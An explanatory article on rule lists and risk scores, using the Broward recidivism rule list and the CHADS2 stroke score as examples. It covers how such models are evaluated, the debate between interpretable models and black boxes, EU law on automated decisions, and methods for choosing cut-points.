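# Rule lists and risk scores: building transparent classifiers and judging what they cost in accuracy

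## What rule lists and risk scores are

Rule lists and risk scores are small predictive models that a person can read in full and often calculate by hand. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules ending in a default prediction, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. A risk score adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a probability. Doctors use risk scores to estimate the chance of a stroke or of death in intensive care. Courts and parole boards use them to estimate the chance of a new offence, and lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Researchers have proposed rule lists for similar decisions.

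### A rule list from Florida

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, published a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. A search algorithm found it in data on Broward County, Florida, from the news organisation ProPublica. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict arrest.
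2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two hypothetical women, aged 22 and 20, each have three prior offences. The 22-year-old does not meet the condition (the "if" part) of rule 1 but meets that of rule 2, so the list predicts arrest. The 20-year-old does not meet rule 1 because she is not male, rule 2 because she is too young, or rule 3 because it requires more than three offences. The default therefore applies, and the list predicts no arrest. The younger woman gets the better prediction, even though rule 1 predicts arrest for men her age. This may reflect a real pattern in Broward County or be an accident of reducing the data to three rules. Either way, anyone who reads the list can find the oddity in a minute.

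The order of the rules matters when their conditions overlap. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences satisfies both rule 1 and rule 3, and rule 1 applies because it comes first. The order doesn't change his prediction here, since all three rules predict arrest. In a list with mixed predictions, swapping two rules could change the result for everyone who satisfies both.

A rule list is a lopsided decision tree. A decision tree starts with a question about the case, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. In a rule list, every "yes" leads straight to a prediction and every "no" leads to the next rule. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a tree can also be turned into a list by writing each path through it as one rule, though the list may be long. There are far fewer lists than trees of a given depth, so the space of lists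 is easier to search, which is partly why Angelino and colleagues chose to work with them.

### A risk score for stroke

Atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but can cause bleeding, so doctors want to know how likely each patient is to have a stroke. In *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, Gage and colleagues (2001) introduced CHADS2, a score for estimating this risk, named after the initials of its items.

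| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 2 |

| Total points | Yearly stroke risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A 76-year-old with hypertension and diabetes gets one point for age and one for each condition. The total is 3, and the table gives a risk of 5.9%.

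Strictly, that figure is a rate of 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years without anti-clotting drugs. Gage and colleagues estimated the table from 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95, of whom 94 returned to hospital with a stroke. With so few strokes, the estimates are imprecise, especially for high scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 7.3 at three points and from 10.5 to 27.4 at six.

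Doctors have since adopted refined versions of CHADS2. In 2010, CHA2DS2-VASc added vascular disease, female sex and a younger age band. CHA2DS2-VA, which removed sex, entered the European guidelines in 2024 (Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*).

Risk scores are related to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant to get a sum s, and turns s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The coefficients can be any numbers, such as 0.37 or −1.82. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, define a risk score as the same formula with small whole-number coefficients, most of them zero. CHADS2 did not come from such a regression, but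 the formula approximates its published table well. If s is −3.95 plus 0.4 for each point, the formula gives 6.0% at three points and is within one percentage point of every value in the table.

Many risk scores start as regressions. In *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a Cox regression and rescaled its coefficients into points from 1 to 5. Cox regression is related to logistic regression but models the time until an event. An earlier clot or stroke, with a coefficient of 0.858, became 5 points. Rounding loses some detail. Diabetes (0.194) got 2 points, while heart failure (0.183) got only 1, the same as high blood lipids (0.088).

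### How to tell whether a model predicts well

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as "arrest" and "no arrest". The Broward list is already a classifier. CHADS2 becomes one when a doctor picks a cut-off, say two points, and treats everyone who scores at or above it.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 past cases with known outcomes. They build the model on 800 of them, the training data, and set aside the other 200, the test data, until the model is final. If the model then gets 140 of the 200 right, its accuracy is 70%. When data are scarce, researchers often use ten-fold cross-validation instead. They split the cases into ten parts, train a model on nine of them, and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been used once for testing, then average the ten results.

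Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. Of the 20,517 patients whom Xie and colleagues analysed, 487 had a stroke within three years. A model that predicted "no stroke" for all of them would be 97.6% accurate but would miss every patient who had a stroke.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two patients who had strokes scored 4 and 2, and three patients without strokes scored 3, 1 and 0. The stroke patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Medical papers usually report the c statistic or C-index, which is either the AUC or a close variant adapted to follow-up time. Gage and colleagues reported 0.82 for CHADS2.

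A score can have a good AUC and still give the wrong probabilities, because AUC measures only ranking. Halving every risk in the CHADS2 table, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and it can fail when a score is applied to new patients. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* reports results for a different group with atrial fibrillation. Patients with three CHADS2 points had 3.72 events per 100 person-years, even though the count included clots other than strokes. The table's figure of 5.9% would have overstated their risk by more than half. The score also ranked patients less accurately in this group, with a C-index of 0.69.

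Ustun and Rudin summarize calibration as one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and 8 of them fall ill, and another 100 have a predicted risk of 20% and 19 fall ill, the gaps are 3 points and 1 point, and the average is 2 points. This number should be reported with AUC, because a model that gave all of Xie's patients the same 2.4% risk would have almost perfect calibration but would not rank any patient above another.

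A model overfits when it captures chance details of its training data along with the real pattern. In an extreme case, a lookup table of 800 different training cases would be 100% accurate on those cases but unable to classify a new one. Rudin and colleagues show a milder example, a decision tree with 16 endings that the 1984 algorithm CART built for a standard test problem. It was right on 75.74% of the training data and 69.44% of the test data. Small models can memorise less, so their training accuracy is usually a better guide to their accuracy on new cases.

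### Black boxes, explanations and readable models

People use "black box" for two kinds of model, which Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Some models, such as deep neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to follow. Others are closed only because their owners keep the formula secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is of the second kind. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. Disclosure would do very little to help people understand a network with millions of parameters.

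One response to a black box is a post hoc explanation, a separate account made after training that approximates or summarises what the model does, such as a simple formula that reproduces most of its predictions. An inherently interpretable model does not need one, because its own form shows how it reaches each prediction. In the Broward list, for example, rule 2 both produces the 22-year-old's result and explains it. But a post hoc explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is, as Rudin points out, wrong for one case in ten. It can also match the predictions while relying on different variables. A model that uses only age and criminal record may appear to use race, because both are correlated with race in the American data.

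"Interpretable" has no single definition, and Rudin argues that it cannot have one, because what helps a person understand a model depends on the field. A doctor may want a model whose predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. Someone checking a bird classifier may want to see which known birds a photograph resembles.

For tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, researchers mostly judge how interpretable a model is by its sparsity, or how small it is. Sparsity can be counted, but the number depends on which parts of the model one counts. The Broward list, for example, has three rules, three variables, or five separate comparisons. The usual justification for using sparsity is an old finding in psychology that people can hold about seven things in mind at once.

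A model's size is only a rough proxy for its interpretability. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They also cite a warning that people are "mentally opposed to too simplistic representations of complex relations". A loan officer may trust a larger model built from sensible factors, such as length of credit and history of default, more than a three-line rule that omits much of what the officer knows to matter.

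### Where the models came from

Risk scores are older than electronic computers. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his method. Burgess compared parole outcomes across 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average, so a high total indicated a low risk of violation. In the published table, which covers 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 to 21 points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4. Illinois began to use prediction in its parole work in 1933, and *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) reports that the prison at Joliet was using a table with the same range.

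Critics objected almost immediately that giving every item one point ignores how much the items differ in predictive power. George Vold tested the objection in 1931 on 1,192 cases from Minnesota and found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later showed that 12 items did as well as Burgess's 21. Simplifying the scores therefore lost little accuracy, but the scores were not very accurate to begin with. Across 22 published tables, Schuessler reports, they cut prediction errors by an average of only 16% compared with predicting the more common outcome for everyone. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general case for linear models whose weights are not tuned to the data.

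Rudin and colleagues list eleven papers on clinical scores, published between 1981 and 2014, including one on CHADS2. They note that no algorithm produced any of these scores from data alone. Experts chose the points for some scores, while statisticians built others by picking variables by hand and rounding regression coefficients. CHADS2 combined two earlier schemes for predicting stroke risk.

Rule lists have a separate origin in computer science, where they are called "decision lists". Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, proved that they are efficiently learnable from examples if each condition combines at most k yes-or-no facts, for a fixed k. Such lists can express everything that a decision tree of depth k can, and more. Rivest's algorithm builds a list that agrees with every training example, if one exists. Such a list rarely exists for real records, since two people with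 identical entries can have different outcomes, and finding the best short list for such data is a much harder problem.

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single variable. On most of 16 standard datasets, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than the trees built by C4, a leading program of the time. Elomaa (1994) replied in *In Defense of C4.5* that the gap was significant even though it looked small.

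Researchers still disagree about whether a model that people can read must predict less accurately than one they cannot. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on the Broward list, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, especially for tabular data. Xie and colleagues start from the more common view that complex models may predict better but are less transparent. Rudin and colleagues accept that shrinking a model almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when it gets extremely small, but they deny that a model has to shrink that far before people can understand it.

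## Deciding whether a transparent model is needed

A hospital or court that wants to use predictions can choose a transparent model, which people can both obtain and read. It can also choose a black box and either add post hoc explanations or leave it unexplained and rely on tests of how often it is right. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* compares these options for medicine and proposes a practical standard, under which opacity is a problem if it makes it harder to know whether a model will work on new patients, or harder for doctors to use its predictions well.

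### Objections to explained black boxes

Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, show how the mismatch arises in LIME, a widely used explanation method. Suppose a black box refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a simple weighted sum that gives the same answer for Steve and presents the weights as the reasons. The weights would be different for another applicant, Stacey, because a weighted sum that matches a nonlinear model for one applicant cannot match it for every applicant.

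This holds for explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of a single decision can be exact. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and it can check this by running the black box again with the lower figure. Such a statement, called a counterfactual explanation, is true of the model even though it leaves out almost everything else about it. Rudin replies that the smallest useful change differs from person to person. One applicant could easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to earn more, and the bank's data may not show which change is easier for a given applicant.

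Wrong explanations don't change a black box's accuracy. If it classifies 95% of new cases correctly, poor explanations leave that figure unchanged, though users lose a way to tell which predictions to doubt. So it doesn't follow, as Rudin also concludes, that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the black box either. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions.

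An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. Rudin shows that, for one picture of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might think the classifier had good reasons for its answer.

An explanation can also name factors the model never used. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula containing race to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Anyone who can run a model can check for this error by changing one input and holding the rest fixed. If changing the postcode never alters the result, whatever the other inputs are, the model does not use postcode. Outsiders cannot run this test on a secret model, but they can see which factors a rule list uses by reading it.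 However, a list that does not mention race, such as the Broward list, can still make predictions that differ by race through its use of age and criminal record.

Many decisions also depend on facts outside the data. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, and needs to know whether the model already accounts for that. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. They could learn it from a list of the inputs alone. A published risk score also shows how much each factor counts. A doctor using CHADS2 can see that an earlier stroke counts twice as much as diabetes, and can compare an unlisted condition with both. But the doctor still has to guess how many points the unlisted condition deserves. If it usually accompanies hypertension, the point for hypertension already covers part of its risk,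 and adding a full point would count that part twice.

### How errors accumulate on long forms

COMPAS uses more than 130 items, and Rudin reports that typing errors in them sometimes determine who gets bail. Suppose a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each item wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a form with n items contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 73% for 130 items and about 5% for five.

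The comparison makes the short form look better than it is, because its errors are rarer but each does more damage. If every item is a yes-or-no question with equal weight, one wrong answer moves a 130-item total by 1/130 of its range and a five-item total by 1/5. Ignoring cancellation between errors, the average shift is 1% of the range for both forms. In CHADS2, for example, overlooking an earlier stroke can lower a patient's score from four points to two, and the estimated yearly risk from 8.5% to 4.0%. Real errors also tend to cluster on carelessly completed forms, so fewer than 73% of the long forms would contain one.

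Besides, the calculation depends on the number of inputs, not on whether the model is secret, so a black box with five inputs would do as well as a five-item score, and a published score with 130 items would do as badly as COMPAS. The advantage of a short published score is that the person being scored can check the entries and redo the sum.

### The case for relying on tests

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine already relies on much that it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although why it works remains uncertain. Evidence of benefit justified both treatments. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make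 breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors' judgement is opaque too, since nobody can inspect how an experienced clinician weighs a patient's age, other illnesses and history.

On this view, accuracy should come first because mistakes injure people. Among 10,000 patients with a disease, a test that detects 90% of them misses 1,000, and one that detects 87% misses 1,300. Anyone who prefers the less accurate test because it is readable has to show what offsetting benefit those 300 patients receive. Without one, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." London adds that a doctor who sees that a variable adds points to a readable model's score may mistake it for a cause and try to treat it, when the model shows only an association.

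London argues that before anyone trusts a black-box model, developers should validate it for one specific task on several data sets and compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. They should also keep auditing it once it is in use. A model tested only on past records falls well short of this standard. A dangerous error can even improve a model's accuracy on those records. One pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because the asthmatic patients in its data had received intensive care.

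Babic and colleagues extend the argument beyond medicine. They hold that people can trust a model if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. In their view, understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol because they trust trials and regulators, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. People would distrust a readable rule for allocating donor organs if it penalised patients who drive red sports cars. But this second example also supports transparency, because people can object to the rule when they can read it, whereas a test of the model's overall performance might never reveal it.

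In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. People usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. Insisting on interpretability means "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". An employer worried about discrimination, for instance, could compare how often a hiring model wrongly rejects men and women.

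The lack of a general definition matters less for short rule lists and risk scores, since anyone can check whether a particular person can follow one. Krishnan's point about ends is harder to answer, but some ends concern a single case. For example, comparing error rates for men and women would not help a rejected job applicant discover that the employer had entered the wrong date of birth.

Rudin's best argument against relying on tests is that a model can pass them for the wrong reasons. One neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new machines. Testing at a second hospital might reveal the drop, but someone would still have to find the cause. Rudin concedes that even a post hoc explanation would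 have exposed the problem here, which rather weakens the case against using such explanations for troubleshooting.

For tabular data, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues reject LIME and similar methods almost as firmly as Rudin. They call simple models "laudable where they can be developed", and their main worry is that such models are hard to build for text and images. London's argument is no reason to prefer a black box that is no more accurate than a readable model. Much therefore depends on how often an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but that is one researcher's experience, drawn largely from projects on health, criminal justice, energy and credit.

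### Trade secrets, gaming and labour

A company may have good commercial reasons not to build a transparent model, even when one would predict equally well. A firm that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a three-line rule list that anyone could copy, and without secrecy it might not invest in building a model. BreezoMeter's air-quality model rated dangerously smoky air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, but Rudin accepts that the company might never have developed it if required to publish it.

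Rudin answers that secrecy lets a company profit from predictions without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a complicated score, while the company that built the score loses nothing. The proposed remedy is to pay developers a lump sum and release the model to the public. That could work for a court system or a national health service, but it would work less well for competing banks, since each would prefer that another bank pay for the model.

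Secrecy also makes models harder to game. If people know which answers improve their score, they can change their answers without changing anything that matters. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. This argument works for some items, since paying bills on time raises the score and makes someone a better borrower, and nobody can game their age. It is much less convincing for fraud detection, where useful warning signs are often habits that a fraudster can drop once the list is published.

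Transparent models also take more work to build. Experts in the field have to help define what makes a model readable and which variables make sense, and finding a good small model is computationally harder than fitting an unconstrained one. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a risk score by hand, adding, removing and rounding items. Many organisations have no analysts trained for this. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra work is still a smaller burden than a flawed model. That is plausible for a score used on thousands of patients, since the work is done once, but less so for a small clinic that needs a model for a few dozen.

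### Two proposals for policy

The stronger of two rules Rudin suggests would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Rudin expects the rule to stop companies selling secret models that predict reoffending, and possibly secret credit scores. But Rudin also warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

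Because the rule applies only when performance is equal, it does not require anyone to sacrifice accuracy, and London's charge of "lethal prejudice" does not apply to it. But it would be hard to enforce. With 200 test cases, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a test that small would rarely show whether a rival at 67% was really worse. Two models could also have the same AUC but different calibration. And somebody would have to look for the transparent model, which may take an expert months to build.

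The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Buyers could then decide whether any gain in accuracy was worth the opacity, and developers would at least have to try the alternative. A developer could still cheat by comparing the black box with a weak interpretable model. Rudin complains in the same paper about studies that might compare CART, from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. The rule relies on the fear of criticism to prevent this, so it would work best if outsiders could obtain the data and build a better interpretable model.

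### What European law requires

The European Union's two main laws on the subject, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, contain neither of these rules. They require organisations to provide information, explanations and human oversight, and an organisation that can do so may use a black box. A separate directive adds rights for people who apply for consumer credit.

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
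|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about solely automated decisions with serious effects | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation and human review, on request, when a credit check involves automated processing | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Transparency towards the organisation using the system, and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
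| AI Act, the same duties for regulated products such as medical devices | As above | 2 August 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin objected that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case that SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

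The word "actually" is a problem for a company that offers only an approximation such as LIME's. But the Court did not require a readable model, and it suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be appropriate. It also held that disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be easy to understand. A bank with a published risk score would therefore still have to tell applicants in plain language which items counted against them, though such a score makes this easy. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

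A lender cannot avoid these duties just by buying its scores from someone else. According to SmarterArticles, the Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The new credit directive goes further and covers assessments that merely involve automated processing.

The AI Act starts from a similar concern. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Article 13 of the Act therefore requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe a rule list, a risk score or any other kind of model. The Act's prohibitions also apply to readable models. Since February 2025,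 the Act has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for these systems had appeared by October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

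Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in decisions that seriously affect them. The article is outside the postponed sections, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. If so, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

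The European Union's amended text exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

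## Turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions

Before an algorithm can fit a rule list or a risk score, someone has to turn measurements such as age and blood pressure into conditions such as "age 75 or over". The choice of cut-points limits which rules the algorithm can find. If the data only record whether people are over 65, no algorithm can find a rule that starts at 75.

### Why the inputs are binary

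A rule either applies to a case or it doesn't, so its condition must be true or false. Computers can also process such conditions very quickly. Users of CORELS, the program that found the Broward list, supply it with these conditions instead of raw measurements such as age or number of offences. Each condition is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per case. Suppose five patients are 58, 63, 75, 80 and 91 years old. "Age 75 or over" is then 00111. If the first, third and fourth patients have hypertension, that condition is 10110. Comparing the strings digit by digit gives 00110 for "age 75 or over and hypertension", so two patients meet both conditions.

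Binary inputs let people calculate a risk score without multiplying. A score that used age directly might assign 0.04 points per year, and it would treat a year as equally important at 40 and at 90.

### How the candidates multiply

Suppose a data set has 10 variables with nine cut-points each. That makes 90 conditions of the form "at or above this cut-point". Joining two of them with "and" gives 4,005 pairs, but 360 of these use the same variable twice and add nothing, since "60 or over and 75 or over" means "75 or over". The other 3,645 pairs bring the total to 3,735 conditions.

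A list of three rules can use any of the 3,735 conditions first, any of the remaining 3,734 second and any of the remaining 3,733 third, which makes about 52 billion possible lists. The predictions don't add to the count, because the best prediction for each rule is the more common outcome among the cases it decides.

| Conditions allowed | Number of conditions | Ordered lists of three |
|---|---|---|
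| Single, "at or above" only | 90 | 704,880 |
| The same, plus pairs | 3,735 | 52 billion |
| Singles and pairs, with "below" as well | 15,120 | 3.5 trillion |

A computer that checked a million lists a second would need about 14 hours for the second row and 40 days for the third. Good search algorithms rule out most lists without checking them, but doubling the number of conditions still multiplies the number of possible three-rule lists by eight. This is why people don't use every possible cut-point.

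### Choosing the cut-points

The easiest cut-points to defend are those a profession already uses, such as 75 for age in CHADS2. Users recognise them, and they can't overfit the new data because nobody chose them by looking at its outcomes. They may be too coarse, though. ProPublica had sorted defendants into under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Angelino and colleagues split the youngest group more finely, which allowed their list to have a separate rule for men aged 18 to 20.

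Conventional limits may also have been set for a different purpose. The usual upper limit for bilirubin, 1.2 mg/dL, separates normal from abnormal results, whereas a classifier may need to separate moderate from severe disease. In *FlagGAM* (2026), Zhao and Welsch tested a method that learns cut-points from data, using patients with a chronic liver disease. The method picked 5.94 mg/dL for bilirubin. Of the 62 patients at or above that level, 58.1% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35.0% of all patients.

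Quantiles are cut-points that put roughly equal numbers of cases in each band. According to *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026), they are stable but can miss thresholds that matter for the outcome. For example, if 3% of patients have a dangerously high potassium level, ten equal bands will put those patients in the same band as another 7% who don't. The paper's method instead starts with many narrow bands and merges neighbours to find bands whose average outcomes differ, while keeping each band above a minimum size.

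*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) tests how many quantile bands are enough by fitting small decision trees to five data sets with different limits on the number of bands.

| Maximum bands per variable | Average number of conditions | Median running time | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1.5 seconds | 78.8% |
| 10 | 139 | 3.0 seconds | 79.1% |
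| 20 | 202 | 7.3 seconds | 79.3% |
| 50 | 344 | 34 seconds | 79.3% |
| 100 | 512 | 120 seconds | 79.3% |

Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 bands. But Tu and Fan used only one split into training and test data, and a third of the runs with 100 bands hit the ten-minute limit before the search had finished. Finer bands might therefore still improve accuracy if the search ran longer.

The most thorough option is to put a cut between each pair of neighbouring values in the data. This loses nothing on the training cases, but the number of conditions can become very large. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), McTavish, Zhong and colleagues report that this turned nine variables in Dutch data on reoffending into 53,890 conditions.

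They took thresholds from a boosted-tree model, a black box that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They listed every threshold in the model, deleted the least important, refitted the model and repeated this until its accuracy on the training data fell. The remaining thresholds became the conditions for a single readable tree. Two leading tree-search programs ran out of time (30 minutes) or memory when given all possible thresholds, but were orders of magnitude faster with the reduced set, and accuracy changed little. The readable tree loses accuracy if the thresholds come from a poor boosted-tree model.

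*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), which shares several authors with that paper, similarly reports that cutting 3,000 to 5,000 conditions to between 40 and 60 made almost no difference to the trees' performance.

Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) reported less favourable results in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*. Their program considers every cut-point without listing them all as conditions. Moving a cut past ten patients can change the number of errors by at most ten, so if the best tree with a cut at age 60 makes ten more errors than the best tree found so far, the program can skip every cut within ten patients of that cut. Across 16 data sets, trees with up to three levels of questions were on average 0.7 percentage points more accurate with every cut-point than with ten quantiles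 per variable, and 1.0 point more accurate than with borrowed thresholds.

Most of that last gap comes from two data sets with seven classes each. On the eight data sets the paper lists as having two outcomes, the average loss was about 0.15 points with borrowed thresholds and 0.3 with quantiles. So for yes-or-no predictions, choosing cut-points that people will recognise usually loses little accuracy, although accuracy fell by a full point on one of the eight data sets with borrowed thresholds.

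Newer methods often start with many cut-points and then narrow them down. Tu and Fan allow up to 100 bands but search only a small, changing set of promising conditions. *ArborEnum* (2026) chooses cut-points so that every possible cut is within a set number of cases of a chosen one. With 1,000 patients who all have different values and a limit of ten patients, 48 cut-points are enough to represent all 999 possible cuts. Shifting one cut by ten patients changes at most ten predictions, so the guarantee is fairly loose, since a tree with three cuts could get 30 more patients wrong in the worst case.

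### Rule mining and minimum support

The support of a condition is the share of cases that meet it. Rule mining means generating combinations of conditions and keeping those with enough support. Adding a condition with "and" never makes a group larger, so if too few people are aged 18 to 20, the program can skip every combination that includes that age band.

Angelino and colleagues started with 17 single conditions for the Broward data. Adding pairs of conditions brought the total to about 130, and dropping those that covered less than 0.5% or more than 99.5% of people left 121 to 123. This filter could not remove a useful rule, because their algorithm adds a penalty for each rule equal to getting 0.5% of cases wrong. With 6,217 people in the training data, a rule has to prevent more than 31 errors to be worth adding, which a rule covering only 30 people can't do.

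Without such a penalty, the analyst has to choose the minimum by judgement. Zhao and Welsch tried minimums of 100, 200 and 400 cases on bank marketing data and got AUCs of 0.803, 0.801 and 0.798, so the choice hardly mattered there. It can matter a great deal in medicine, where a high minimum would discard a condition that few patients meet, even if nearly all of those patients died.

### Missing values

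Angelino and colleagues left out 307 of 7,214 people because their records were incomplete. That is acceptable when fitting a model, but a hospital must assess a patient even if nobody measured her lactate.

One solution is to make "not measured" a condition of its own, as Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) do in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. Suppose the conditions for lactate are "2 or over", "4 or over" and "not measured". A patient with a value of 5 gets yes, yes, no, and a patient with 1.2 gets no, no, no. An unmeasured patient gets no, no, yes. Only the third condition distinguishes her from the patient with 1.2, and it lets the algorithm give her a different number of points.

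Zhao and Welsch add this condition only when missingness itself helps to predict the outcome. Otherwise a missing value meets no condition and adds nothing to the score. When they hid half of the test entries at random, their model's AUC fell by an average of 0.039 on three data sets, compared with 0.052 for an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve per variable. In practice, values are rarely missing at random. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so a missing result may be a sign of good health in one hospital and of a broken analyser in another. A score that relies on missingness may fail when testing habits change.

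### What a single cut throws away

Many statisticians think continuous variables should not be cut in two at all. Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei argued in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression: a bad idea* (2006) that splitting them discards information and that searching the data for the "best" cut-point biases the results.

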